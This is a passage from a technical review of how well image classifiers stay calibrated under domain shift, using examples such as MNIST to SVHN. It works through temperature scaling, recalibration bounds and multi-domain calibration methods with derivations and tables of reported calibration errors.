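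$$E\,\bigl|r(\hat{P}) - \hat{P}\bigr| \;\geq\; \bigl|E[r(\hat{P})] - E[\hat{P}]\bigr| = |\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}|$$

The last step holds because averaging the accuracy at each confidence level over all images gives the overall accuracy. The same argument works for ECE, with sums over bins in place of expectations. The two sides are equal when the classifier is overconfident at every level (as in the shifted digit results) or underconfident at every level.

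The bound also applies after recalibration. A calibrator that doesn't change the predicted classes leaves accuracy on SVHN at 29.6%, so it must bring mean confidence below 39.6% to get the calibration error below 10%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this inequality and derive from it a bound that compares the two domains. They study language models that grade answers, but the proof needs only a stated probability and an outcome that is right or wrong. Let $A_s$ and $A_t$ be the accuracies in the source and target, and $C_s$ and $C_t$ the mean confidences. The difference between accuracy and confidence in the target breaks down into three parts:

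$$A_t - C_t = (A_t - A_s) + (A_s - C_s) + (C_s - C_t)$$

In the worst case for the bound, the second and third parts offset the first, which gives

$$\text{calibration error in the target} \;\geq\; |A_t - A_s| - |C_t - C_s| - |A_s - C_s|$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero. A drop in accuracy therefore proves miscalibration only to the extent that it exceeds the change in mean confidence. From MNIST to SVHN, accuracy fell by 69.5 points and mean confidence by 10.4, and the gap between them on MNIST was 0.8. The calibration error on SVHN must therefore be at least 58.3%, and the measured ECE was 59.96%. From MNIST to USPS, the bound is 19.6%, and the ECE was 21.26%. The bound is slightly too low in both cases because it subtracts the small overconfidence on MNIST, which actually added to the overconfidence on the target.

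The bound gives only a minimum for the calibration error in the target, which can be large even when the bound is zero. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the predictions have a confidence of 25% and half have 75%. In the source, each group's accuracy matches its confidence. In the target, the predictions at 25% are right 75% of the time, and those at 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy and mean confidence are 50% in both domains, so the bound is zero, but the calibration error in the target is 50%.

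In practice, a small change in accuracy is also weak evidence about how well a calibrator fitted on source data will work on the target. Across 448 transfers between language tasks, Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) between the accuracy gap and the change in squared error from applying such a calibrator.

### When calibration carries over

A shift in the images doesn't always damage calibration. Dong and colleagues derive a necessary and sufficient condition for it to survive, which they call the expectation consistency condition. For top-label calibration, let $c(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's prediction for image $x$ is correct. Under covariate shift, and with the same classifier in both domains, $c(x)$ is the same wherever the image comes from. The condition is that, for every confidence level $p$,

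$$E_s\bigl[c(X) \mid \hat{P} = p\bigr] = E_t\bigl[c(X) \mid \hat{P} = p\bigr]$$

The theorem is that accuracy at confidence level $p$ is equal in the two domains exactly when this equation holds. The proof is short. An image determines its own confidence, so the accuracy at level $p$ is the average of $c(x)$ over the images that receive confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \hat{P} = p) = \int c(x)\, P(x \mid \hat{P} = p)\, dx$$

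Only the second factor can differ between the domains. The two domains have equal accuracy exactly when their averages are equal. Dong and colleagues prove the same result for class-wise calibration, with a single label's probability in place of the confidence, and for canonical calibration, with the whole vector of probabilities.

The condition is much weaker than requiring the two domains to contain similar images. Their supports don't even have to overlap, provided that $c(x)$ is well defined for images that occur only in the target. Source and target images at each confidence level can be entirely different, as long as the model is equally accurate on both sets. The condition preserves the source's calibration at each level, whether good or bad. If predictions with 80% confidence are correct 70% of the time in the source, they will also be correct 70% of the time in the target. The overall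 ECE can still change, because the target may have a larger share of its images at levels where the calibration error is large.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the condition with a single input number $X$ and two labels. In the source, $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. In the target, the mean is +0.5. The classifier gives the first label a probability of $1 - 0.25X^2$, while its true probability is $1 - 0.5|X|$. (Both formulas give valid probabilities only for $X$ between −2 and 2, so the example strictly requires cutting off the tails.)

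The classifier gives a probability of 75% to inputs where $1 - 0.25X^2 = 0.75$, which are $X = -1$ and $X = 1$. In the source, −1 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as 1, so about 73% of these inputs are −1 and 27% are 1. These shares are reversed in the target, but the true probability of the first label is 50% at both points, so that label is correct half the time in both domains.

The same holds at every other level, because both formulas depend only on the distance of $X$ from zero. At a stated probability $s$, the true probability is $1 - \sqrt{1 - s}$ in both domains, so the shift does not change the classifier's calibration. The classifier is overconfident about the first label at every level between 0 and 100%, and the error is largest at $s = 0.75$, where it reaches 25 percentage points.

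A small change to the example breaks the condition. Suppose the true probability of the first label were 90% at −1 and 10% at 1, and the classifier still gave it 75% at both. The first label would then be correct for 68% of the source inputs at this confidence level and 32% of the target inputs. The classifier would be overconfident by 7 percentage points in the source and 43 in the target, even though the inputs and their densities were the same as before. Calibration is fragile when a confidence level combines inputs the classifier usually gets right with inputs it usually gets wrong, because it then depends on their proportions.

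Pampari and Ermon constructed a case of this kind by drawing source and target points from two-dimensional normal distributions with different covariances and labelling both sets by the same rule. They trained a network that learned the rule imperfectly, then calibrated it on source data. Among points given a confidence of 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% of the source points were positive, but nearly all the target points were. The network was underconfident on those target points, so a broken condition doesn't always lead to overconfidence. They also note that a network that had learned the true label probabilities would have been calibrated in both domains. Every input with a confidence of 75% would then have a true probability of 75%, whatever the mix of inputs.

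### Why the shift from MNIST to SVHN breaks the condition

Most digit images have a clear label, so $c(x)$ is close to 1 if the classifier chose the right digit and close to 0 if it didn't. For digits, the condition therefore amounts to equal accuracy on MNIST and SVHN at every confidence level. The published averages show that the two datasets are far from meeting it. For the classifier of Park and colleagues, at least 99% of the MNIST images with a confidence above 50% were classified correctly. On SVHN, at least 79% of all images had a confidence above 50%, and at most 37% of those were classified correctly. Confidences above 50% could be distributed differently on the two datasets, but that alone could explain the difference in accuracy only if the classifier were wrong on most of the few MNIST images with middling confidence.

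Confidence falls less than accuracy because a network can still assign high confidence to images it misclassifies. In MNIST, a few distinctive strokes are enough to identify a digit, and a network learns to rely on them because nothing else in the dataset produces them. In SVHN, part of a neighbouring digit, the edge of a shadow or a textured wall can produce similar features. A 5 misclassified as a 1 because of the digit beside it can therefore receive the same confidence as a correctly classified 5. MNIST contains no examples of such errors, so the network isn't trained to distinguish them from correct classifications.

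Calibrating a network on its source images doesn't keep it calibrated on images from another domain. Dong and colleagues calibrated a ResNet20 trained on USPS and SVHN and measured an ECE of 1.5% on the source but 16.2% on MNIST. With a larger network, they measured 1.5% on ImageNet photographs and 55.8% on sketches of the same thousand categories.

Checking the condition requires target labels or an estimate of $c(x)$. Dong and colleagues use such an estimate to build a training loss. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration in the target without labels or an assumption that replaces them. The condition also limits calibrators that replace each confidence level with a corrected one. If a model's predictions at 90% confidence are nearly always right on MNIST and usually wrong on SVHN, no single corrected figure is accurate for both. A correction fitted to MNIST can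 still reduce calibration error on SVHN, but only if it lowers confidence by more than the MNIST images justify at the confidence levels of most SVHN images.

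## Temperature scaling fitted on source images

Without labelled target images, a user can still fit a temperature on labelled source images and apply it to the target. The two digit studies got very different results with this method on SVHN. Park and colleagues reduced the ECE of their MNIST classifier from 59.96% to 10.28%, while Dong and colleagues found almost no change with three networks.

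### How source images determine the temperature

Park and colleagues fitted the temperature by gradient descent, with 1,000 passes through their held-out source images. The loss contains only source logits and labels, so a given set of source images gives the same temperature whether the target is USPS, SVHN or any other dataset.

Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, set out the condition that the best temperature satisfies under log-likelihood. Writing $z_{i,k}$ for the logit of digit $k$ on image $i$, $y_i$ for the true digit, and $p_{i,k}(T)$ for the probability after scaling, the condition is

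$$\sum_{i} z_{i,y_i} = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} z_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(T)$$

The left side adds up the logits of the true digits. The right side adds up, for each image, the average of the ten logits weighted by the network's own probabilities. On a correctly classified image the true digit has the largest logit, which no weighted average can exceed, so lowering the temperature always reduces the loss on that image. On a misclassified image, raising the temperature usually reduces the loss. If the true digit's logit is below the plain average of the ten, the loss keeps falling as the temperature goes to infinity and every digit's probability approaches 10%. If the true digit is a close second, the best temperature for that image is finite. The fitted temperature balances these effects across many correct images and a few mistakes.

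The compromise has a simple form if the predicted digit leads all nine others by the same margin $m$ on every source image, including the images the network gets wrong. With an error rate of $e$, the condition becomes confidence = $1 - e$, and solving for the temperature gives

$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\bigl(9(1-e)/e\bigr)}$$

Park and colleagues used squared error, which gives the same temperature here because it is also lowest when confidence equals accuracy. The temperature therefore depends on the network's margins and error rate on source images.

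An accurate network makes few mistakes, so its temperature is poorly determined. In *Attended Temperature Scaling*, Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2018) calibrated a LeNet-5 on a fifth of the MNIST test images. At an accuracy of 99.0%, those 2,000 images would contain about 19 mistakes. Ordinary temperature scaling gave a temperature of 1.645, while a variant that also uses images near the boundaries between digits gave 2.832. ECE on MNIST was 0.67% with the lower temperature and 0.35% with the higher, so the choice made little practical difference without a domain shift.

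### Opposite results on SVHN

The table shows how temperatures fitted on source images affect the digit classifiers of Park and colleagues. The mean confidences follow from the error rates and the two calibration errors, as before.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.83% | 0.18% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
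| MNIST | USPS | 21.26% | 12.16% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 33.94% | 28.63% | 99.8% | 94.5% |
| USPS | MNIST | 42.43% | 36.89% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 59.96% | 10.28% | 89.6% | 39.6% |

Temperature scaling removed more than four fifths of the calibration error on SVHN, the hardest target, but less than a sixth on the shifts from USPS to MNIST and from SVHN to MNIST, so the size of the shift doesn't determine how well the method works.

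Dong and colleagues found much smaller effects. Their source is again the two digit collections other than the target. The figures are means and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Target | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 27.3 ± 2.6% | 27.7 ± 1.3% |
| MNIST | DenseNet40 | 23.4 ± 1.8% | 21.6 ± 1.7% |
| USPS | LeNet-5 | 22.9 ± 1.5% | 22.7 ± 1.1% |
| USPS | ResNet20 | 9.1 ± 0.7% | 9.1 ± 0.8% |
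| USPS | DenseNet40 | 15.7 ± 0.8% | 13.1 ± 1.0% |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 61.9 ± 6.2% | 61.3 ± 5.9% |
| SVHN | ResNet20 | 68.2 ± 6.4% | 68.1 ± 6.1% |
| SVHN | DenseNet40 | 80.8 ± 6.3% | 77.2 ± 7.0% |

On SVHN, the largest improvement was 3.6 points, compared with almost 50 for Park and colleagues.

Results also conflict on whether temperature scaling helps more from MNIST to USPS or from USPS to MNIST. Pampari and Ermon used LeNet-5 networks whose training had included unlabelled target images. When the shift was from USPS to MNIST, a source-fitted temperature cut the ECE from 30.9% to 15.4%. When it was from MNIST to USPS, the ECE only fell from 20.6% to 19.6%. Park and colleagues found the larger improvement from MNIST to USPS. The pair of datasets therefore doesn't determine the result either, and the explanation has to involve the individual networks.

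### One temperature on three test sets

The MNIST rows in Park and colleagues' results are the most informative because they appear to come from one network with one temperature. That temperature lowered mean confidence by 0.75 points on MNIST, 9.7 on USPS and 50.0 on SVHN.

Saturation explains how the effects can differ so much. Suppose, as before, that the predicted digit's logit exceeds the other nine by equal margins. A temperature of 2 halves these margins. For a source image with a margin of 16, confidence falls only from 99.9999% to 99.7%. For a target image with a margin of 4.35, it falls from 90% to 49%, but for one with a margin of 12, it falls only from 99.99% to 98%.

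If the network classifies 30% of the target images correctly, temperature scaling reduces the calibration gap from 60 points to 19 when every target margin is 4.35, but only from 70 points to 68 when every target margin is 12. The source images, temperature and accuracy are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the target margins, which the fitting does not use.

Park and colleagues do not report their fitted temperatures, but their figures imply that the one for MNIST was at least about 2.4. Temperature scaling lowered the mean confidence on SVHN from 89.6% to 39.6%. For a given starting mean, a temperature above 1 lowers the mean most when every image has the same confidence and its other nine digits are tied. In that case, the margin between the top logit and the others shrank from 4.35 to 1.77, which takes a temperature of about 2.4. Any other spread of confidences would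 need a higher temperature to produce the same fall.

A temperature of at least 2.4 also implies that most MNIST margins were very large. The rough margin of 9.3 estimated earlier from mean confidence would have shrunk to 3.9, leaving a confidence of about 84%. The actual mean after scaling was 99.2%, and an image needs an original margin of about 17 to have that confidence at a temperature of 2.4. The earlier estimate was so low because a few uncertain images account for most of the small shortfall from 100%. For the same reason, many USPS images could have much larger margins than their mean confidence of 98.7% suggests, which would explain why the temperature had a moderate effect there.

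The low ECE on SVHN was partly luck. Fitting the temperature on MNIST brought the mean confidence there to 99.2%, close to the accuracy of 99.1%. The same temperature happened to bring the mean confidence on SVHN to within 10 points of the accuracy of 29.6%. On USPS, it left the mean confidence 11.6 points above the accuracy.

Better performance on the source can even shrink the correction on the target. The table applies the temperature formula to source images with a margin of 16. The row for a 0.3% error rate is the worked example above.

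| Source error rate | Fitted temperature | Target confidence, margin 4.35 | Target confidence, margin 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.36 | 41% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 2.00 | 49% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.76 | 57% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1.40 | 71% | 99.8% |

When the model makes fewer mistakes on the source images, the fitted temperature is lower and confidence on the target images stays higher. Wrong labels in the source set would count as confident mistakes, raising the temperature and lowering target confidence. This could improve calibration on SVHN.

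The choice between the two temperatures for LeNet-5 would also matter much more after a shift than on MNIST, where the ECEs were only about 0.3 points apart. At a target margin of 4.35, a temperature of 1.645 gives a confidence of 61%, while 2.832 gives 34%.

### What could explain the difference between the studies

Large target margins would explain Dong and colleagues' results on SVHN. If their networks had mean confidences close to 100% on SVHN, a temperature of 2 would lower confidence by 3.6 points at a margin of 11 and by 0.6 points at a margin of about 15. The uncalibrated ECEs are consistent with such high confidence, and the earlier estimate for DenseNet40 was at least 90.8%. The small differences between the three networks may not mean much, since the standard deviations are about 6 points.

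Temperatures close to 1 would also explain the results, whatever the margins were. The other image collections that Dong and colleagues tested give this explanation some support. They used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the shift from ImageNet photographs to sketches. In 15 combinations of network and target, temperature scaling never changed the ECE by more than 2.1 points. It seems unlikely that margins were large enough on every one of these targets for a temperature of 2 to have so little effect. On the digits, too, only DenseNet40 improved by more than a point on any target.

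It isn't obvious why the temperatures would have been so close to 1. Mozafari and colleagues found temperatures of 1.6 for LeNet-5 on MNIST, and 1.4 and 2.1 for two networks trained and calibrated on SVHN. But they also report a case similar to the results of Dong and colleagues. For a network that classified bird species, ordinary temperature scaling gave a temperature of 1.000 and left the ECE at 6.0%, while their variant gave 1.101 and reduced the ECE to 3.6%.

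Besides their different sources and image formats, the two digit studies used different networks and training, which could affect the temperature or the margins. Park and colleagues trained a small forecaster with one hidden layer by plain gradient descent for 500 epochs. Dong and colleagues trained larger networks for 100 epochs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The loss used to fit the temperature probably doesn't explain the difference in results. If Dong and colleagues followed Guo and colleagues in using log-likelihood, confident mistakes would have counted more than under squared error. That would usually raise the temperature and make the correction larger.

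Neither digit study reports the temperatures, so the published tables can't distinguish between the two explanations. Dong and colleagues have released their code, so someone could test this directly by retraining the networks on MNIST and USPS and recording the fitted temperature and the SVHN margins. A temperature near 1 would mean that the networks needed almost no correction on the source images. A temperature of 2 or more, with SVHN margins mostly above 11, would mean that the correction was substantial but the softmax remained saturated.

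### Temperatures below 1

A source-fitted temperature can also make calibration worse. It nearly doubled two of the three calibration errors that Park and colleagues measured on Office-31, a dataset of office objects.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Webcam | 43.82% | 26.69% | 82.2% | 64.2% |
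| DSLR | Amazon | 35.09% | 66.21% | 65.0% | 96.2% |
| Webcam | Amazon | 27.48% | 54.59% | 68.8% | 96.6% |

The classifier trained on DSLR images was right on only 30% of the Amazon images, but calibration raised its mean confidence from 65% to 96%. Temperature scaling raises confidence only when the temperature is below 1. The argument used to find a minimum temperature for the MNIST classifier, applied to 31 classes instead of ten, shows that the temperature was at most about 0.6 for both the DSLR and webcam classifiers.

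A network that is underconfident on its source images needs a temperature below 1. In the simple model with ten digits, a margin of 4 gives a confidence of 86%. If the network is right 99% of the time, the best temperature is 0.59, which raises the confidence to 99%. The fitted temperatures suggest that the DSLR and webcam classifiers were already underconfident on source images, so their fairly low confidence on Amazon was not due only to the shift.

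In the extreme case, the classifier makes no mistakes on the source images. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero and all confidences approach 100%, and the optimiser stops at a positive temperature only because it runs out of steps or reaches a limit. A classifier is more likely to make no mistakes on a small calibration set. Park and colleagues held out 74 DSLR images, and a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would classify all 74 correctly almost half the time. They didn't publish the number of mistakes on those images, so an absence of mistakes is a likely explanation but not a certain one.

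The same effect could explain some results of Pampari and Ermon, who trained a ResNet50 on webcam images after pretraining on ImageNet. A temperature fitted to webcam images reduced the ECE on DSLR images from 9.6% to 2.3% but raised it on Amazon images from 4.5% to 13.6%. If the network was underconfident on webcam and DSLR images, a temperature below 1 would have helped on DSLR and caused overconfidence on Amazon. With DSLR as the source and Amazon as the target, the ECE hardly changed, from 14.7% to 14.5%, whereas Park and colleagues saw it rise by 31 points. The harm therefore depends on the network and the fit as well as the two collections.

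A user can detect this danger without target labels by checking whether the fitted temperature is below 1. Such a temperature raises confidence on every target image, including those the network gets wrong. If accuracy is likely to fall on the target, leaving the network uncalibrated is usually safer than applying it. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which is the right direction for an overconfident network, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration.

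### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A more flexible calibrator can fit the source images more closely, but it still learns only from them. Platt scaling, in the form that Pampari and Ermon use, feeds the network's outputs into a logistic regression. With ten digits, the regression can have 100 weights and 10 constants, while temperature scaling has one parameter. The regression can also change how the digits rank by probability, which can change the predictions and the accuracy.

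Platt scaling was less reliable than temperature scaling in their experiments. From MNIST to USPS, it raised the ECE from 20.6% to 25.8%. From USPS to MNIST, it did slightly better than temperature scaling and reduced the ECE to 13.4%. On Office-31, it gave a higher ECE than temperature scaling in all six tests, and from DSLR to Amazon it nearly doubled the ECE, from 14.7% to 27.8%.

Some of this may be ordinary overfitting, which can occur without any shift. Mozafari and colleagues tested a similar method, matrix scaling, on photographs of 200 bird species, which meant fitting 40,200 parameters to about 940 images. Accuracy fell from 76% to 39% and the ECE rose from 6.0% to 29.4%, even though the calibration and test images came from the same collection. Temperature scaling kept the accuracy at 76% and lowered the ECE to 4.0%.

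Isotonic regression replaces each stated probability with a corrected one. It chooses the corrections that best fit the calibration labels without ever giving a higher original probability a lower corrected one. Pampari and Ermon used it in their example with two-dimensional points, where the probabilities were accurate on the source but not on the target. In the reliability diagram for the target, calibrating on source data could be worse than not calibrating.

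Neither digit study tested isotonic regression on a shift from MNIST to SVHN, but it would face two problems there. First, it would have little data at lower confidence levels. The MNIST classifier of Park and colleagues had a mean confidence of 99.92%, so at most about 80 of the 10,000 MNIST test images can have had a confidence of 90% or less. With a calibration set like that, a few dozen images would determine the corrections for every SVHN image in this range. Second, nearly all of the many MNIST images with confidences close to 100% would be correctly classified, so the calibrator would leave confidences in that range high, even for misclassified SVHN images.

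Temperature scaling uses the same temperature at every confidence level. A temperature that makes a small correction at a margin of 17 must therefore make a large one at a margin of 4, even if few source images have margins that small. This helped Park and colleagues on SVHN, but it would not help with target images whose margins are as large as those of the source images.

### Calibration losses used in training

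Calibration can also be part of training. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, so the ECE is hard to add to the usual training loss because of its bins. A small change in the weights usually leaves every image in its bin, but when an image crosses a boundary, the bin averages jump. Soft-ECE and DECE therefore use softened versions of the ECE, in which an image can belong partly to several bins, with more weight on the bins closest to its confidence. A third method, KDE, replaces the bins with a smooth estimate of how the probability vectors are distributed and applies to all ten probabilities at once.

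Dong and colleagues tested all three without giving them any target images. On SVHN, the ECE hardly moved.

| Network | Uncalibrated | Soft-ECE | DECE | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 ± 6.2% | 62.2 ± 5.5% | 60.8 ± 5.2% | 62.5 ± 5.8% |
| ResNet20 | 68.2 ± 6.4% | 67.5 ± 5.9% | 66.9 ± 6.1% | 67.8 ± 6.3% |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 ± 6.3% | 81.2 ± 5.9% | 79.5 ± 6.1% | 81.1 ± 6.2% |

No change exceeds 1.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs. DECE has a slightly lower ECE than the uncalibrated network in every row and on the handwritten targets, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. On PACS and the ImageNet sketches, none of the three methods changed the ECE by more than 1.5 points.

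The methods work on the source, where Soft-ECE gave the ResNet20 mentioned earlier its low ECE. The Soft-ECE loss can also work on SVHN. When Dong and colleagues used it with labelled target images, it reduced the ECE there to about 1% or less.

These losses may do little to prevent saturation when they use the training images. Once a network classifies all of those images correctly, the calibration error is lowest when its confidence is 100%, so the calibration loss favours the same large margins as the ordinary training loss. Using labelled images held out from training would correct some of this overconfidence, but only enough to match the network's error rate on the source. That error rate is low on MNIST and USPS, so a network can be well calibrated there and still have almost 100% confidence on most SVHN images.

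## Calibrating on altered images or several known domains

A temperature fitted on source images depends heavily on the network's mistakes, and an accurate digit classifier makes very few. A user without target images can still distort the source images until the network makes more mistakes, or add labelled images from other domains. The temperature can also vary from image to image, rising for unfamiliar ones. All these methods are calibrated before the shift, so they work only if the calibration images resemble the target in some respect.

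### Distorted and unrelated images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random noise to the held-out images, then fit an ordinary calibrator to the noisy images and their original labels. They draw each image's noise variance from ten levels, chosen separately for each dataset so that the network's accuracy falls in equal steps to chance. For an MNIST classifier, accuracy would fall from about 99% to 10%, with an average of about 55%.

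The simple model with equal margins gives an idea of the effect on the temperature. In this model, the log-likelihood condition for the best temperature reduces to

$$\sum_i m_i\,(\hat{q}_i - a_i) = 0$$

where $m_i$ is the margin on image $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ the confidence after scaling, and $a_i$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistake. In the earlier example, clean images with a margin of 16 and an accuracy of 99.7% gave a temperature of 2.0. Now add as many noisy images, with a margin of 8 and an accuracy of 10%. The temperature rises to 4.2, which lowers confidence to 83% on the clean images and 43% on the noisy ones. One temperature can't suit both groups, so it leaves the network underconfident on clean images and overconfident on noisy ones.

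Tomani and colleagues tested on distortions other than the noise used for calibration. On shifted, rotated, sheared or zoomed CIFAR-10 images, a VGG19 network had an average ECE of 15.8% with a temperature fitted on clean images and 5.3% with one fitted on noisy images. On distorted ImageNet images, calibrating on noisy images lowered the ECE of five of seven networks but raised VGG19's from 4.5% to 9.3%. On clean ImageNet images, temperatures fitted on noisy images left the ECE about as high as with no calibration. Isotonic regression fitted on noisy images avoided this problem, probably because it can lower moderate confidences without changing high ones.

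Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a variation that keeps the source images unaltered and adds images unrelated to the task. For every ten calibration images, they added one photograph of a texture, labelled with equal probability for every class. The loss on a texture is lowest when the network predicts equal probabilities, so the textures raise the temperature. The table applies the simple model to both methods, with a margin of 8 on the textures too.

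| Calibration images | Temperature | Confidence on clean source images | Target confidence, margin 4.35 | Target confidence, margin 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 2.0 | 99.7% | 49% | 98% |
| Ten clean for each texture | 2.8 | 97% | 34% | 89% |
| Half clean, half noisy | 4.2 | 83% | 24% | 66% |

If the network is right on 30% of the target images, then at a margin of 4.35, calibrating on textures almost closes the gap between confidence and accuracy, and calibrating on noisy images lowers confidence too far. At a margin of 12, even calibrating on noisy images leaves a gap of 36 points. Both methods lower confidence by an amount that doesn't depend on the target, so it may be too small or too large.

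Noisy source images used for calibration must give the network the same accuracy at each confidence level as target images do, but they don't have to look like them. This is the consistency condition of Dong and colleagues, applied to the calibration set. Noisy or blurred MNIST probably doesn't meet it for SVHN because it has no shadows, textured walls or neighbouring digits. It also lacks colour, but that doesn't matter for the grey SVHN images used by Park and colleagues. Neighbouring digits add complete strokes, while noise mostly obscures existing ones, so the network's margin may be larger when it misreads a crowded digit than when it misreads a noisy one.

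### Temperatures from several known domains

Real images from other domains can also supply the missing mistakes. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) train a classifier on one or two domains and calibrate it on labelled images from two or three others. They cluster the calibration images by their features in the network's last hidden layer and fit a temperature to each cluster. Each target image gets the temperature of the cluster whose centre is closest to its features.

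The table gives their average ECEs on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, ordered from least to most realistic.

| Unseen domain | Source-fitted temperature | One temperature for all calibration domains | Cluster temperatures | Target-fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 20.2% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Infographics | 24.6% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
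| Sketches | 17.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Clip art | 11.7% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Paintings | 16.8% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Photographs | 11.2% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 2.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the additional domains and little from the clusters. The remaining error is largest at the two ends of the scale. Gong and colleagues explain this by support overlap, since a style in the middle has neighbours on both sides. With $w$ for the importance weight, now relative to the calibration set, and $\ell$ for the loss on one image, they show that the average loss in the calibration set, $L_c$, and in the target, $L_t$, can differ by at most

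$$|L_c - L_t| \leq \sqrt{\text{Var}(w)\; E_c[\ell^2]}$$

More overlap reduces the variance of $w$ and tightens the limit. But there is no guarantee for SVHN when the only other digits are handwritten, because the calibration set then doesn't cover SVHN.

USPS could still help as a calibration domain for an MNIST classifier. Park and colleagues' classifier was overconfident on USPS when they used a temperature fitted on MNIST, so a temperature fitted on USPS would almost certainly be higher. The higher temperature would also lower the mean confidence on SVHN towards the accuracy, or below it, but fitting on USPS does not control how close the two end up.

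*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses linear regression instead of the clusters. The method fits a temperature to each known domain and trains the regression to predict it from an image's features, so every new image gets its own temperature. The table compares this method with a single temperature for all the known domains, for one network, ResNet-50.

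| Images | Uncalibrated | Single temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted ImageNet photographs | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Microscope images of cells | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Photographs of landmarks | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

These are average ECEs on domains that the regression had not seen, but some of them differed little from the known ones. In the ImageNet test, the known domains were the clean photographs and the distortions at the weakest and strongest of five levels, and the unseen domains were the three levels in between. A theorem in the same paper bounds the error on an unseen domain by the errors on the known domains plus a term that grows with the distance between the unseen domain and the closest mixture of the known ones. No mixture of MNIST and USPS is close to SVHN's street photographs, so the regression would have to extrapolate, and a linear formula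 doesn't guarantee that the extrapolated temperature is positive.

Clusters help even less when all the calibration images come from one domain. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested clusters on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks learned from daytime images of European cities, and calibration error rose roughly fortyfold on images with fog, rain, snow or darkness. Temperatures from 16 clusters of European images brought little improvement, and changing the brightness, contrast or colour of some of those images didn't reliably help. When the calibration set also contained labelled images like those in the test, the clusters did about as well as target-fitted calibrators in most settings. Clusters of MNIST images would have the same weakness, because every SVHN image would get the temperature of the closest cluster,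 however far away it was.

### Temperatures that rise with unfamiliarity

Another method did better in the same experiments. It trains a small network to predict a temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits. De Jorge and colleagues trained this network only on European images, yet it lowered the ECE considerably in bad weather and darkness, and for some models it did better in those conditions than a single temperature fitted to the target images. This is the best evidence that source images alone can prepare a calibrator for a strong shift. It may not carry over to digits, because one street image provides about two million pixels to learn from, while a held-out set of 10,000 MNIST images contains only about 90 mistakes.

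Density-aware calibration uses a much simpler measure of unfamiliarity. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, divide the logits of image $x$ by

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x)$$

where $s_l(x)$ is the distance in layer $l$ between the features of $x$ and those of its $k$-th nearest training image. They use $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and fit the weights on source images by squared error. The weights $w_l$ can't be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. A second calibrator, such as ordinary temperature scaling, can then adjust the result.

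Tomani and colleagues tested the method on distorted CIFAR and ImageNet photographs. Adding it to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE for all 12 networks, by 0.02 to 5 points. Roschewitz and colleagues got mixed results on more realistic shifts. The method helped substantially on mammograms from other scanners, made some calibrators worse on tissue images from other hospitals, and had little effect on many of the other datasets.

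Density-aware calibration doesn't need calibration images that look like the target, but distance must predict mistakes in the target as it does among the source images. With MNIST as the source, the weights would have to be fitted to small differences in distance among MNIST digits. Suppose the fitted temperature rises linearly from 1.8 at a distance of 0.1 to 2.4 at a distance of 0.3. Extending that line to a distance of 1.2, where an SVHN image might lie, gives a temperature of 5.1. If the temperature had reached only 2.1 at 0.3, the result would be about 3.5. For an SVHN image with a margin of 12, confidence would be 54% in the first case and 78% in the second. A few MNIST mistakes could be enough to change the fit from one to the other.

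Distance can also fail to reflect the shift. Pearce and colleagues found unfamiliar images with familiar last-layer features, and such images would get almost the same temperature as source images. Using the earlier layers as well should reduce this problem, because their features may still reflect a textured wall or a shadow. Neither study of the method included digits.

### Tests with SVHN as the unseen domain

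In *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) report results on digits for several of the other methods. They state that the earlier methods remain limited when the source and target differ severely. Their own method adds two penalties to the loss for fitting the temperature. It treats the mean and standard deviation of each feature map in an early layer as the image's style, and the normalised feature map as its content.

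The first penalty measures how much the network's prediction changes when an image is given the style of an image from another source domain. The second measures the change when the image is given the content of another image of the same class. The first penalty is large when the network is confident in an answer that changes with the style, and a higher temperature reduces it. The method therefore relies on the source domains differing from one another in style much as they differ from the target, and MNIST alone has almost no variety of style.

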